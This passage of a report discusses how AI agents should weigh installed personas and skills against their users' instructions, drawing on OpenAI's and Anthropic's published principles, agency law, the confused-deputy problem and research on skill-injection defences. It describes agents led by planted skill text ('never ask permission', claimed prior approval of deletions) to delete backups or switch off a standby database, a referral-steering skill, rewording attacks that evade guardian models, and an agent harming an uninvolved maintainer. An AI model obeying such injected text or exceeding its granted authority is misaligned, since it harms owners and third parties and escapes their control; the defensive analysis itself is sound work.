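Personas may lower d' as well as shift the bias. In the long role-play conversations that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied, personas initially lowered H and raised F, so d' must have fallen. The experiment with risk-tolerant and risk-averse personas can't show whether this happens in agents, because it counted risky actions but not needless caution.

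The same distinction helps explain the results of training. After Phi-4-mini-reasoning learned to reason about priority, one kind of prompt injection succeeded 57.9% of the time, up from 39.5%, but the model's score for helpful responses in the same test also rose, from 33.3% to 71.7%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase in successful attacks to the trade-off between rejecting attacks and rejecting too much. The trained model gave fewer harmful answers than before on two other safety tests, so it hadn't become less cautious in general.

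### Why personas strain the ranking

A hierarchy tells a model what to do when two instructions conflict. If the founder skill says to delete old backups and the owner has said to ask first, the agent should ask first. But the skill also advises switching off idle machines, and the owner never mentioned the standby database. The skill shares the owner's goal of cutting the bill, so by the 2024 definition this advice looks aligned and the agent should follow it. The agent could then ruin the shop by switching off the standby database, without breaking the order of authority.

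Kariyappa and Suh define conflict more broadly, so that an action also conflicts with a higher instruction if it goes beyond what the user or operator has authorised. Switching off the standby database might then count as a conflict. However, the agent has to infer the extent of its authority from a short request, and the persona can influence that inference. An agent with a ruthless founder persona would read "cut the bill" as permission for far more than a cautious assistant would.

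None of the benchmarks above tests a persona that conflicts with a user's explicit rule. Geng and colleagues list role-playing characters among the kinds of instruction they didn't test, which they say may follow different patterns from formatting rules.

Skills cause a further difficulty because they are legitimate instructions, so an agent can't just ignore them. McCauley and colleagues distinguish content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. For example, if an operator tells an agent to obey a permission checker, the agent should do so even though the checker's decisions arrive as tool output. A document that merely claims such authority doesn't have it. The shop owner delegated some authority to the founder skill by installing it, but probably didn't say how much, so the agent can't treat every line of the skill as the owner's own wish. The models tested in Skill-Inject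 sometimes gave a skill too much authority even when an operator's policy warned them against the action.

Explicit priority numbers would help with part of this. In an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues, the developer's configuration has a priority of 82, the user's message has 61 and a skill file has 40. An agent that respected these numbers would ask before deleting the backups, but the numbers would not cover the standby database.

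The ranking gives persona files too much authority. Since SOUL.md is part of the system prompt and the owner's request is a user message, a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would rank a founder persona copied from a stranger above the owner's request. Training models to follow the system prompt more strictly would make this worse, unless the software also tracked who wrote each part of the prompt.

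## How should an agent weigh an installed persona against its user?

An agent should treat an installed persona as advice that carries only as much authority as the installer meant to give it. The agent can follow the persona on matters the user left open, but not when it conflicts with what the user has said or plainly wants. This rule combines principles that OpenAI and Anthropic have published with older ideas from law and computer security. It would also fix the problem with SOUL.md, because the authority of a persona copied from a stranger would come from whoever installed it, not from its place in the system prompt.

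### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI (2025) set out that order in the version of October 2025, which uses "developer" for what is here called the operator:

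1. *Root*: fixed rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. *System*: OpenAI's rules that can vary, for example with the product or the user's age.
3. *Developer*: instructions from the company or person who builds on the model.
4. *User*: instructions from the person using the product.
5. *Guideline*: weak defaults that context alone can override.
6. *No authority*: tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

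A persona mostly affects the guidelines. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. For its own consumer products, OpenAI promises that customisation will never override anything above guideline level, except where local law requires it. It encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers to do the same.

Some limits apply to particular kinds of character. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a root-level section added in October 2025 discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they see it as a companion. The model should also refuse violent or sexualised immersive role-play with teenagers.

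The body of a skill usually arrives as tool output, so it has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to it. In October 2025, OpenAI added to the Spec that a model may sometimes infer this delegation if following the tool output serves what the user wants and causes no side effects the user didn't intend. This is the closest the Spec comes to a rule for skills. The founder skill's advice to switch off the standby database might meet the first condition, since the owner wants a lower bill, but it would fail the second.

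The clarification does not specify how high the delegated text ranks. Under the Spec, if two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. The agent opens the founder skill after reading the owner's request, so if the skill had the owner's rank, a line such as "never ask permission" would cancel the owner's rule about deletions. OpenAI can hardly have intended that, so it is sensible to read the delegated text as ranking below the person who delegated to it.

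OpenAI treats custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT configured by third parties, differently from other extensions. It counts their makers as developers, so the makers' instructions outrank the user's. The same founder persona would therefore have more authority than the user as a custom GPT, but none of its own as a skill file. This is partly justified, because someone who opens a custom GPT is using another person's product, while someone who installs a skill is adding a part to their own agent. But many users probably wouldn't notice the difference.

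The 2026 revision also changed the principle of controlling side effects from a root-level rule to a user-level one. Mowshowitz regretted the change but cites Claude Opus's judgment that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do. It could matter for skills, since users can explicitly waive user-level rules and it is unclear whether "never ask permission" in a stranger's file counts as the user's waiver.

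The release note on the revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on context, memory, personalisation, human agency and oversight, but doesn't mention skills. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. An installed persona that is neither hostile nor fully authorised would have been a useful difficult case.

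### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on judgment than on ranked rules. Anthropic names itself, operators and users as the three kinds of principal. Operators can give Claude a persona with a different name and personality, but they can't use the persona to make Claude abandon its principles. Anthropic compares Claude to a good actor, whose own values stay the same in every role.

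A persona also can't change Claude's honesty about what it is. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona". The Musk skill's instruction to give one disclaimer and then stay in character is compatible with this rule only if Claude drops the character when a user sincerely asks whether it is an AI.

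Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool output as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should take into account that the email contains them and then do what its principals would want. An agent can apply the same rule to a skill and still use it. The owner's choice to install a cost-cutting skill is information about what the owner wants, and the agent can follow the skill's methods for that reason.

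Anthropic also asks Claude to scrutinize requests that loosen its behaviour more than requests to be more careful. Claude therefore needs less justification to follow "always ask before deleting" than "never ask permission", even if both come from the same file.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Personas set by operators | Allowed within root and system rules | Allowed within Anthropic's limits |
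| What a persona can't change | Root rules, and in OpenAI's own consumer products anything above a guideline | Absolute prohibitions, core principles, and honesty about being an AI |
| Text from tools and files | No authority unless a higher instruction delegates it | Information, not commands |
| Delegated authority | Can be implicit if it fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects | Can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents |
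| Installed skills | No level of their own | No category of their own |

OpenAI's ranking works best when instructions conflict, but a persona often affects behavior when they don't. Anthropic's approach could handle the standby database better, because a conscientious assistant would see the danger without needing a rule. However, this approach depends on the assistant's character staying constant under the persona, and the experiments on role-play and steering show that this doesn't always happen.

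### The delegation argument

Both documents leave the authority of an installed skill to inference. One way to work it out has three steps:

1. The author of an extension is not a principal, so the author's wishes have no claim on the agent.
2. Installing the extension is an act by a principal, and it lends the text some authority.
3. That authority reaches only as far as the installer could reasonably have meant.

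The conclusion is that an agent should follow a persona where the installer would have expected it to, but not where the persona works against them. Nearly all the disagreement is about the third step. What an installer "could reasonably have meant" depends on what they knew, such as the skill's name and description, the task they set and their other instructions. A line deep in a file they never opened is very weak evidence of what they meant.

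The law has long dealt with a similar problem, because people often act for others under incomplete instructions. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American law, an agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. This authority covers steps that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

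Under *apparent authority*, someone without actual authority can still bind a principal to a deal with an outsider who believes they have it. The belief must be reasonable and must come from something the principal said or did; the person's word alone is not enough. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let one director act as managing director without appointing him. The company had to pay the architects he hired because the board's conduct had made him appear to have the authority.

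An AI agent dealing with its owner resembles an agent working out its actual authority. When it reads the skill, it also resembles an outsider facing someone who seems to speak for the owner. Because the owner installed the skill, the agent can reasonably believe that its instructions on how to look for savings carry the owner's authority. If the skill adds that the user has already approved all deletions, the agent has only the author's word for it, and the author can't create authority by claiming to have it.

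The analogy has limits. These legal rules mostly determine who is responsible to whom, and they assume that agents are people or companies, not software. Apparent authority sometimes binds principals to deals they never wanted, to protect outsiders who relied on appearances. The author of a skill has no such claim to protection. An agent should therefore set the limit close to actual authority, based on what the owner seems to want rather than what the skill makes the owner appear to want.

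### The confused deputy

Computer security offers a second source of support. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident on a shared commercial computer system. The system's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

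The compiler held one permission from the system's operators and another from the user who ran it. It used the operators' permission to carry out the user's request, without anyone breaking into the system. Hardy proposed tying each permission to the request it was meant for, so that the compiler would write the user's file with the user's own permission.

The shop's agent could make the same mistake. The owner gave it access to the cloud account to cut the bill safely. The founder skill's author has no access to that account, but if the agent deletes the backups because the skill recommends it, the author has in effect used the owner's access.

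Unlike Hardy's compiler, an agent can consider who gave it access and for what purpose before it takes a consequential action. But the persona might influence its answer, since an agent thinking like a ruthless founder could conclude that the owner gave it access so that it could be ruthless. The confused deputy is therefore a good argument for limiting what a persona can authorise, but a weaker one for trusting the agent to apply that limit by itself.

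### Objections

Choosing a persona doesn't always make its priorities the user's. If the shop owner wrote "prefer deletion to resizing" in the agent's SOUL.md, or read the line and decided to keep it, the agent should treat it as the owner's instruction. But someone who installs a skill after reading a one-line description hasn't endorsed everything in it. In OpenClaw, the text can even change after installation, and the agent will reread it. Choosing the founder persona shows that the owner wants bold suggestions about costs, not that they have stopped caring about the customer database.

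A good expert should sometimes correct the user, but openly. A human accountant who thinks a client is making a mistake says so, and doesn't secretly move the client's money. In a passage of the 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly writes that the model can help users reflect but shouldn't treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". A founder persona can therefore tell the owner that two years of backups is absurd, but the owner still decides. Waiting for that decision can do harm when the owner is asleep and the matter is urgent, in which case the agent should look for a step it can undo.

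Under the delegation argument, an agent should follow a skill by default. Most lines in most skills, such as the order in which to check a cloud account, conflict with nothing the user wants, so installation is reason enough to follow them. The agent needs stronger evidence only when a line contradicts a principal, works against the purpose of the task or would lead to serious harm. Some object that an agent that distrusts every skill is useless, but the delegation argument doesn't imply such distrust. The objection is stronger against procedures that require approval for every step, since users soon stop reading the requests.

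The hardest objection to answer is that "what X would do" is too vague to serve as a standard. Famous founders have contradicted themselves, and most have never said anything about a small shop's standby database. The agent has to guess, and its guess may reflect the model's stereotype of a founder more than any real founder. Kassis found that personas without sources sometimes made an agent misstate an expert's known position.

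This objection is largely correct, and it's a good reason to rank the persona low. A vague standard can still suggest options the user hadn't considered, or help the agent choose between two acceptable ones. It can't justify an expensive or irreversible choice, because the agent could probably have used the same founder to justify the opposite. Explicit rules in a skill are less vague, but the agent can assess each one on its merits, so the founder's name adds little.

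### A decision procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis. The last column shows how far the two companies' documents support each step.

| Step | What the agent checks | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer limits | Does the model's developer forbid the action? | Direct, in both documents |
| 2. Operator rules | Does the operator forbid or require it? | Direct, in both |
| 3. Explicit user instructions | Has the user said anything that covers it? | Direct, in both |
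| 4. The user's evident purpose | Would it damage something the user obviously wants to keep? | Direct for following intent; judging that intent independently of the persona is an inference |
| 5. The persona | Which of the remaining options does the persona favour? | Partial: OpenAI allows implicit authority for tool output, but the persona's exact place is an inference |
| 6. A question to the user | Are the stakes high enough to stop and ask? | Direct for asking about destructive actions; the threshold is an inference |

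Step 4 largely decides the standby database case. Under the Spec, an instruction is out of order if it conflicts with either the wording or the implied intent of a higher one. OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. In March 2026, OpenAI also said that agents must fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* likewise explains the latest revision by saying that models need good judgment where their instructions run out.

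The agent should work out the user's purpose before it consults the persona. Otherwise the persona will influence how the agent understands that purpose, which is supposed to limit the persona. OpenAI's Model Spec has a related rule that lower-ranking content must not affect how the model interprets higher principles. That rule protects the Spec's own principles, so applying it to a user's request would extend it.

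The agent can still take into account that the user installed the persona. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz adds that such context shouldn't override the details of a request. An installed persona fits this description because it is evidence of the user's tastes, but weaker evidence than the user's own words.

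For the last step, a simple rule is to ask if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the user would object to the action, L is the loss if the agent goes ahead against the user's wishes, and c is the cost of interrupting. The rule assumes that the user will answer correctly when asked. Suppose an interruption costs the shop owner $5 worth of time. If there is a 5% chance that the owner would object to stopping an idle server, and a mistake would cost $20, the expected loss is $1 and the agent should go ahead. If there is a 30% chance that the owner would object to losing the standby database, and its absence could be expected to cost the shop $20,000, the expected loss is $6,000 and the agent should ask.

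These figures are invented, and real agents have only rough estimates, but the formula shows how a persona could get around the procedure. A ruthless founder would assume that the owner doesn't mind, play down the possible loss and resent the interruption, which lowers p and L and raises c. The agent should therefore estimate all three from what it knows about the owner. It also shouldn't use the formula to override an explicit rule. The owner said to ask before deleting anything, so the agent has to ask even about an empty disk.

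### Applying it to the cloud bill

| Proposed action | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write in short, impatient sentences | Persona | Do it |
| Shrink the oversized servers | The user's purpose | Do it, after checking that the shop will still run |
| Switch off the unused test environment | Persona | Do it and tell the owner |
| Delete the old backups | Explicit instruction | Ask first |
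| Shorten the retention period for backups | Explicit instruction | Ask first |
| Switch off the standby database | The user's purpose | Leave it running, or ask |

The persona can legitimately influence what the agent does with the test environment. A cautious assistant might have shrunk it or only mentioned it in a report, while the founder persona would rather turn it off. The agent can follow the persona here because nobody has used the environment since spring and the owner can turn it back on. The agent must first check that switching the machines off won't erase anything, because some cloud servers lose the contents of their temporary disks when they stop.

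Mowshowitz notes that, under the new Spec, the model must not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This rule applies almost exactly to shortening a retention period, since the agent would be leaving the deletion to the cloud provider's software.

The owner's only explicit rule doesn't cover the standby database. But the shop evidently keeps a spare copy of its customer records so that it can survive a failure, and nothing in the request to save money suggests that this has changed. OpenAI compares an agent to a consultant who may take only the actions, and incur only the costs, that the client has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. A consultant who removed a client's only fallback to cut a monthly bill could hardly claim implicit agreement.

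When the agent asks about the backups, it can keep the founder's clipped style as long as it states what would be lost, how much money the deletion would save and whether anyone could recover the data. It should not say that a serious operator would approve the deletion, because that pressures the owner without adding information.

### When the user says "decide as X would"

Suppose the owner now tells the agent, "Decide as Musk would." This makes the persona part of an explicit user instruction, so it moves from step 5 to step 3 and can justify bolder choices. The agent might switch off several little-used services where it would otherwise have suggested switching off one.

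The specific rule about asking before deletions should still apply after the general instruction to act like a founder who never asks permission. Under the Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts it, but the model should assume that earlier context still applies when that is plausible. Although these two instructions seem to conflict, the owner could easily have meant both, as someone might tell a new manager to be bold but to check with them before laying anyone off. If the agent really can't tell, it can ask once and apply the answer to the whole task.

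"As X would" is also ambiguous about whose interests count. A founder cutting costs at their own company can accept the risk of a failure, knows how much money is in the bank and will bear the consequences. The owner presumably wants the founder's way of thinking applied to the *shop's* interests, as though the founder worked for the shop. If so, even a faithful imitation shouldn't take risks with the customer database. The agent should also say which choices it attributes to the founder and why, so that the owner can reject a doubtful one.

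The owner could go further and write, "Decide as Musk would, including about deletions, and don't ask me." That explicitly waives confirmation and gives the agent the authority to delete the backups. The agent could reasonably mention once, preferably before starting, that the deletion is permanent, but the decision belongs to the owner.

However, a user can waive only their own protection. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to respond without asking, but the agent harmed a maintainer who had agreed to nothing. If the shop's backups contain records that customers are entitled to see, or that the law requires the shop to keep, the user's waiver isn't enough, and the agent has to return to the developer's limits, which also protect other people's interests.

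### When the operator installed the persona

Now suppose the owner rents the agent from a company that manages cloud accounts, and this company installed the founder persona without telling anyone. The persona's authority comes from the company, which is the operator and so outranks the owner, who is the user. The company may well have had a good reason, such as wanting every customer to get decisive advice.

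The delegation argument still applies, with the operator as the installer. If the company copied the persona from a marketplace, the persona author's text has only the authority the company meant to give it. A company that sells cost control presumably wanted the agent to sound decisive and look hard for savings, but it is unlikely to have wanted the agent to ignore customers who ask for a say over their own backups. So the owner's rule stands, even though the persona is in a higher-ranking slot.

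The answer changes if the company, as operator, has written an explicit rule, such as "Never ask the customer for confirmation." That rule outranks the owner's instruction, so the agent may have to stop asking. It can still leave the backups alone, which satisfies both the operator's ban on questions and the owner's ban on unapproved deletions. The agent can then tell the owner that it won't remove backups in this product, so that the owner can do it some other way. Whatever the operator's instructions, Anthropic requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why.

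If the company has also ordered the agent to delete every backup older than a year, the agent can't satisfy everyone. Read strictly, the ranking puts the operator's order first, but Anthropic also limits what operators can order. They may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Destroying a customer's data against their stated wishes would probably exceed that limit, unless the customer had accepted the policy when signing up. The agent should stop and tell the owner that it can't carry out the task as instructed.

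A persona could also serve the operator's interests in ways that are harder to notice. The company might earn a commission on certain servers and install a founder persona that favors them. Companies can legitimately promote their own products, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let operators keep their instructions confidential. But the owner is relying on the agent for advice about the bill and doesn't know that it is also serving the company's interests.

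In the law of agency, someone who acts for both sides of a transaction generally needs the informed consent of both. By that standard, the agent would have to disclose the commission, or at least not present the persona's preference as neutral advice. Anthropic's ban on manipulating users against their interests supports a similar conclusion, but it does not create a general duty to reveal who chose the persona. The agent can reduce the problem without revealing anything confidential by comparing the servers, including those that earn the company nothing, on price and performance.

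## What protections work, and what do they cost?

The most reliable protections limit what an agent can do, because these limits apply no matter what text the model has read. They can stop an agent from deleting a shop's backups, but they also block some useful work and don't prevent bad choices that the agent's permissions allow. Warnings and other added text help less. Finding out whether a persona changes an agent's priorities requires testing.

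### Testing a persona before installing it

A founder skill usually combines a character with decision rules, so running an agent with and without the skill can't show which of the two changed its behaviour. A two-by-two test can. The tester writes four versions of the skill:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without the persona | Neutral text only | "Remove a resource before trying to shrink it" |
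| With the persona | A description of the ruthless founder | The description and the rule |

The model, the task and the owner's instruction to ask before deleting stay the same. The four texts should also be equally long, since a longer text might weaken the owner's instruction just by adding distance. The tester can pad the shorter ones with neutral material that contains no advice, such as a history of data centres.

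A task can show a persona's effect only if the agent's behavior has room to change. Kassis's tests of judgment were inconclusive because the agent did almost perfectly without a persona. For the shop, the tester needs copies of cloud accounts in which a sensible agent could reasonably make different choices. The tester should pick them using only runs with the neutral text, because picking the accounts in which the agent did something dramatic under the founder persona would exaggerate the effect.

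The effect is the difference in how often the agent takes a given action. Suppose the action is switching off the standby database without asking, and the tester runs each version 200 times. These numbers are invented:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without the persona | 4% | 22% |
| With the persona | 10% | 40% |

Call the four rates N (neither), F (framing only), R (rule only) and B (both). Then

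framing effect = ½ × [(F − N) + (B − R)] = ½ × (6 + 18) = 12 points

rule effect = ½ × [(R − N) + (B − F)] = ½ × (18 + 30) = 24 points

interaction = B − F − R + N = 40 − 10 − 22 + 4 = 12 points

The full skill raises the rate by 36 points, and the rule accounts for two thirds of that increase. Together, the persona and the rule raise the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the persona adds 6 points without the rule and 18 with it. An owner could keep the founder persona and delete the rule, which would lower the rate from 40% to 10%.

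If the runs are independent, the framing effect is more than four standard errors from zero, while the interaction is only 2.3. Runs on the same account tend to resemble each other, though, so ten runs on each of twenty accounts give better evidence than 200 on one. The tester should count unapproved deletions separately, since a persona could shift priorities without causing overrides. Counting how much real waste the agent finds is also useful, because a persona that makes the agent more thorough may justify a small increase in risk.

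Few people who install skills do anything like this. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for organisations, does call for an evaluation before deployment, on every model the organisation uses. It asks for three to five representative queries per skill, which is enough to check whether the skill opens at the right moment. But if the agent takes an action in one run out of ten, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it. One of the guide's criteria is whether Claude follows the skill's instructions accurately. By that measure, a skill that tells the agent to act as a reckless founder scores highest when the agent is most reckless.

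### Warnings and filters

A protection has to prevent harm while still allowing legitimate work. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tests this by pairing each malicious skill with a harmless twin. A defence succeeds only if the malicious skill does no harm and the twin still does its job, so a defence that simply blocks or allows every skill fails.

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) measures both the effectiveness and the drawbacks of defences in an extension of the Skill-Inject benchmark. It compares two kinds of defence, using 48 of the benchmark's planted instructions in 139 combinations with ordinary tasks.

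The first kind of protection adds text to the system prompt. One version was a general security policy of 48 rules. The other was a warning about the specific attack in the skill, which a real defender couldn't write because it requires knowing the attack in advance.

The second kind puts a *guardian*, another copy of the model, between the agent and the skill. The static guardian rewrites the skill once, before the session. The dynamic guardian answers questions about the skill while the agent works. In both cases, the agent is supposed to receive the guardian's account of the skill instead of the original.

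| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General policy | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Warning about the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dynamic guardian | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Static guardian | 7.2% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 52.5% | 88.0% |
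| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Dynamic guardian | 2.9% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Static guardian | 5.0% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | None | 12.2% | 72.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Dynamic guardian | 2.9% | 66.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Static guardian | 2.9% | 67.0% |

Even when warned about the exact attack, Sonnet still followed it in nearly a quarter of cases. Both guardians did better, but it is unclear which works better on Sonnet. The reported attack success rate against the dynamic guardian is 12.9%, but the paper's appendix counts only ten successful attacks, which would be 7.2%.

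The guardians lowered the other two models' task success by four to seven points. The researchers could score only 100 tasks, so chance could explain differences of this size. The drop looks larger in a second experiment on 43 combinations chosen because they were vulnerable to reworded attacks. In that experiment, the dynamic guardian cut task success from 58.1% to 39.5% with the original wording.

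That experiment also shows how much the results depend on phrasing. Fujinuma and colleagues translated the skills or presented the same planted instructions differently, and counted a combination as vulnerable if at least one wording worked. Without a guardian, 81.4% of the combinations were vulnerable. The static guardian reduced this to 39.5% and the dynamic one to 18.6%.

The static guardian's rewriting damaged some skills. It merged each skill's files into one, and the skill for presentations lost 58% of its text. About half of the rewritten skills referred to files that no longer existed. After rewriting, 17.6% of the planted instructions remained, mostly because they read like ordinary operating steps. The guardian had no information about what the user wanted, so it couldn't distinguish a company's backup server from an attacker's.

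A guardian would probably do little about a careless persona. The guardian's prompt contained no particular security instructions, only a request to explain the skill accurately, so the attacks disappeared as a side effect of summarising. But an accurate summary of a founder skill should include "never ask permission". The summary might still help by turning a first-person character into a description of one. The two-by-two test could measure this if the guardian's version were added as a fifth text.

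### Limits on what the agent can do

A skill has no permissions of its own. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that it acts with whatever access the agent's session already has. The skill format's optional "allowed-tools" list names tools that the agent may use without asking. Despite its name, it doesn't limit the agent to those tools, so a skill that lists only a file reader can still lead the agent to use the shell.

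Real limits have to come from outside the model. In *SkillGuard* (2026), each skill declares the permissions it needs, much as a phone app does, and the software grants, checks and records them. Li and colleagues similarly propose isolating each skill according to what it declares and blocking connections to any internet address it hasn't declared, which would not affect a skill that needs no network.

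Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes an agent that could read its conversation history and send Slack messages, which together were enough to leak the history. Permission to read something doesn't limit where the agent sends it. *RuntimeTickets* describes a system that sets those limits before the run, fixing who may receive anything from the agent and how much it may send in total. A checkpoint on every outgoing connection enforces both limits.

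A simpler option for the shop owner is a restricted login, which most cloud providers let customers create. The owner could give the agent a login that can resize and stop servers but can't delete anything. The agent then couldn't delete backups, regardless of the founder skill's instructions. The login would also have to block changes to retention settings.

Such limits fail when one permission covers both safe and dangerous actions. With the same login, an agent that is allowed to stop servers can shut down the unused test environment, which is a sensible saving, but also the standby database, which is a dangerous one. The owner could exclude the standby database by name, but only after realising that it was at risk.

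### A persona that only a human can publish

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that applies limits of this kind to personas as well as actions. L3M runs agents and is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. A human gives the first agent a *grant*, a list of what it may do, and an agent can create others only within its own grant. The software offers the model only the tools that the grant covers.

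A persona in L3M consists of three text files, which hold working instructions, a personality and lasting memories. Several agents can use the same persona, and its text goes at the top of each one's system prompt. Because this is the most privileged text an agent reads, no agent can have permission to change the shared version. Changes follow a fixed path:

1. Each agent gets its own copy of the persona and may edit it freely.
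2. An agent that supervises others can read their records and draft an improved persona from what they learned.
3. The draft stays with the agent that wrote it until a human reads the changes and publishes them with a command that agents can't use.
4. Agents that already use the persona can then adopt the new version, and new agents start from it.

A hostile web page that takes over one agent therefore can't rewrite the persona of all the others. The rule doesn't stop an agent from gradually making its own copy more combative, as may have happened with MJ Rathbun, but L3M's version control would keep the dated history that was missing in that case. The rule also depends on the human, who could publish a stranger's founder persona without reading it and so put it at the top of every agent's prompt.

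Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker will sometimes control everything the model tries to do, and they rely on the grant to contain the damage. Computer-checked proofs cover many of the individual checks, such as the check that a new agent's grant never exceeds its creator's. The researchers argue, but haven't proved, that the checks together make the system secure, and they say a hijacked agent can still do harm within its grant.

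They measured what this costs on 37 programming and system tasks from Terminal-Bench, with Claude Opus 5 in every setup.

| Setup | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only actions that it can undo or that a human limited in advance | 27.0% |

The last two rows give the fairest measure of the limits' effect, since the rest of the setup is the same. Removing the shell reduced the number of solved tasks by about a third. Part of the gap between L3M and Claude Code probably exists because nobody has tuned L3M for efficiency. None of the tasks involved an attack or compared personas, so the figures measure only the loss in performance.

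### Asking before irreversible actions

L3M tries to ask owners fewer questions so that they keep reading them. It reviews no action that it can undo or that a human has limited in advance. A second model judges every other action. If the reviewer calls the action safe, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the agent can choose a safer method, withdraw, or defend its choice. The human decides only if the two models still disagree.

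In the tests, that happened for 2.4% of the reviewed actions. Review made no clear difference to how many tasks the agent solved, but it increased model calls by about 85% and added a median of 8.6 seconds per reviewed action. It saves human attention only if the reviewer is right. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the reviewer judges partly from the agent's stated reason, which can leave out something important. A founder persona could make that reason more persuasive, though the reviewer needn't have the persona in its context.

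When a request reaches the owner, the software rather than the agent should describe what approving it would do. If the agent writes the description, the persona can influence the wording.

A rule about irreversible actions would still not cover switching off the standby database, which looks reversible because the owner can switch it back on with one click. But if the main database fails while the standby is off, the lost orders can't be recovered.

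### Fixed versions and renewed review

An owner who has tested one version of a skill needs to keep running that version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends *pinning*, which means installing a specific version rather than always taking the latest, and signatures that show who wrote the skill. In its guide, Anthropic tells organisations to pin the skills they use in production, keep the previous version as a fallback, give every update a full security review, and not let authors review their own skills. If a skill isn't pinned on Anthropic's API, a new version from anyone in the workspace immediately changes what the agents run.

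Pinning would have protected users who installed the Paperclip copies in the first days, when the copies were still harmless. But it takes extra work and delays legitimate fixes. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, OpenClaw picks up changed skills mid-session by default, though the user can turn this off. An operator can also have a program approve or reject every installation and update, and OpenClaw blocks the change if the program gives no valid answer.

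A pinned skill can still change its advice if it gets part of its content from the internet. Unit 42 found an example on ClawHub called money-radar, which presented itself as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links there. The publisher could update the recommendations at any time without changing the installed file.

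The money-radar skill had no founder or other character, but it is the clearest real case in this report of a third party profiting from an agent's choices. The agent did not break any instruction from a user who had asked for a good broker. OpenClaw deleted the skill after Unit 42 reported it, along with four other skills that had got past the marketplace's checks.

Pinning also preserves any flaws the persona already had, and it doesn't stop the underlying model from changing. The same founder skill may have a different effect on a new model, so the owner should repeat the test when the developer releases one.

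### Keeping the persona away from the tools

Another approach separates the text an agent obeys from the text it only reads. L3M supports a *quarantined reader*. When an agent needs information from an untrusted page, a small program gives the page to a temporary agent with no permissions, asks it one question and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Whatever the page contains, it can pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the main agent per question, though it can still cause a wrong answer.

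This doesn't work directly for a persona skill, because the user wants the agent to follow the skill's advice. It could work if the job were split between two agents. The shop's main agent would have the tools but no persona. It would list the possible savings, except anything the owner had ruled out or plainly wanted to keep. It would then ask a second agent, with the founder skill but no tools, to mark each one "cut", "keep" or "unsure". The founder's text would never enter the context of the agent that runs commands.

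Nobody seems to have tested this with personas. The owner would lose the founder's voice and any idea that wasn't on the list, and those may be most of the reason they installed the skill. The main agent could also leave out a good saving or include a dangerous one.

### What the platforms require

OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code", read them before enabling them, and use a sandbox for risky work. It also warns that restricting which skills an agent can see doesn't restrict what the agent can do in the shell.

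ClawHub scans every skill with VirusTotal and other tools, rescans active ones daily and blocks those it judges malicious. Its labels run from "Pass" to "Malicious". OpenClaw tells users that a "Pass" doesn't replace their own judgment. When it announced the scanning, OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill that uses ordinary language to direct an agent toward harm won't trigger a virus signature.

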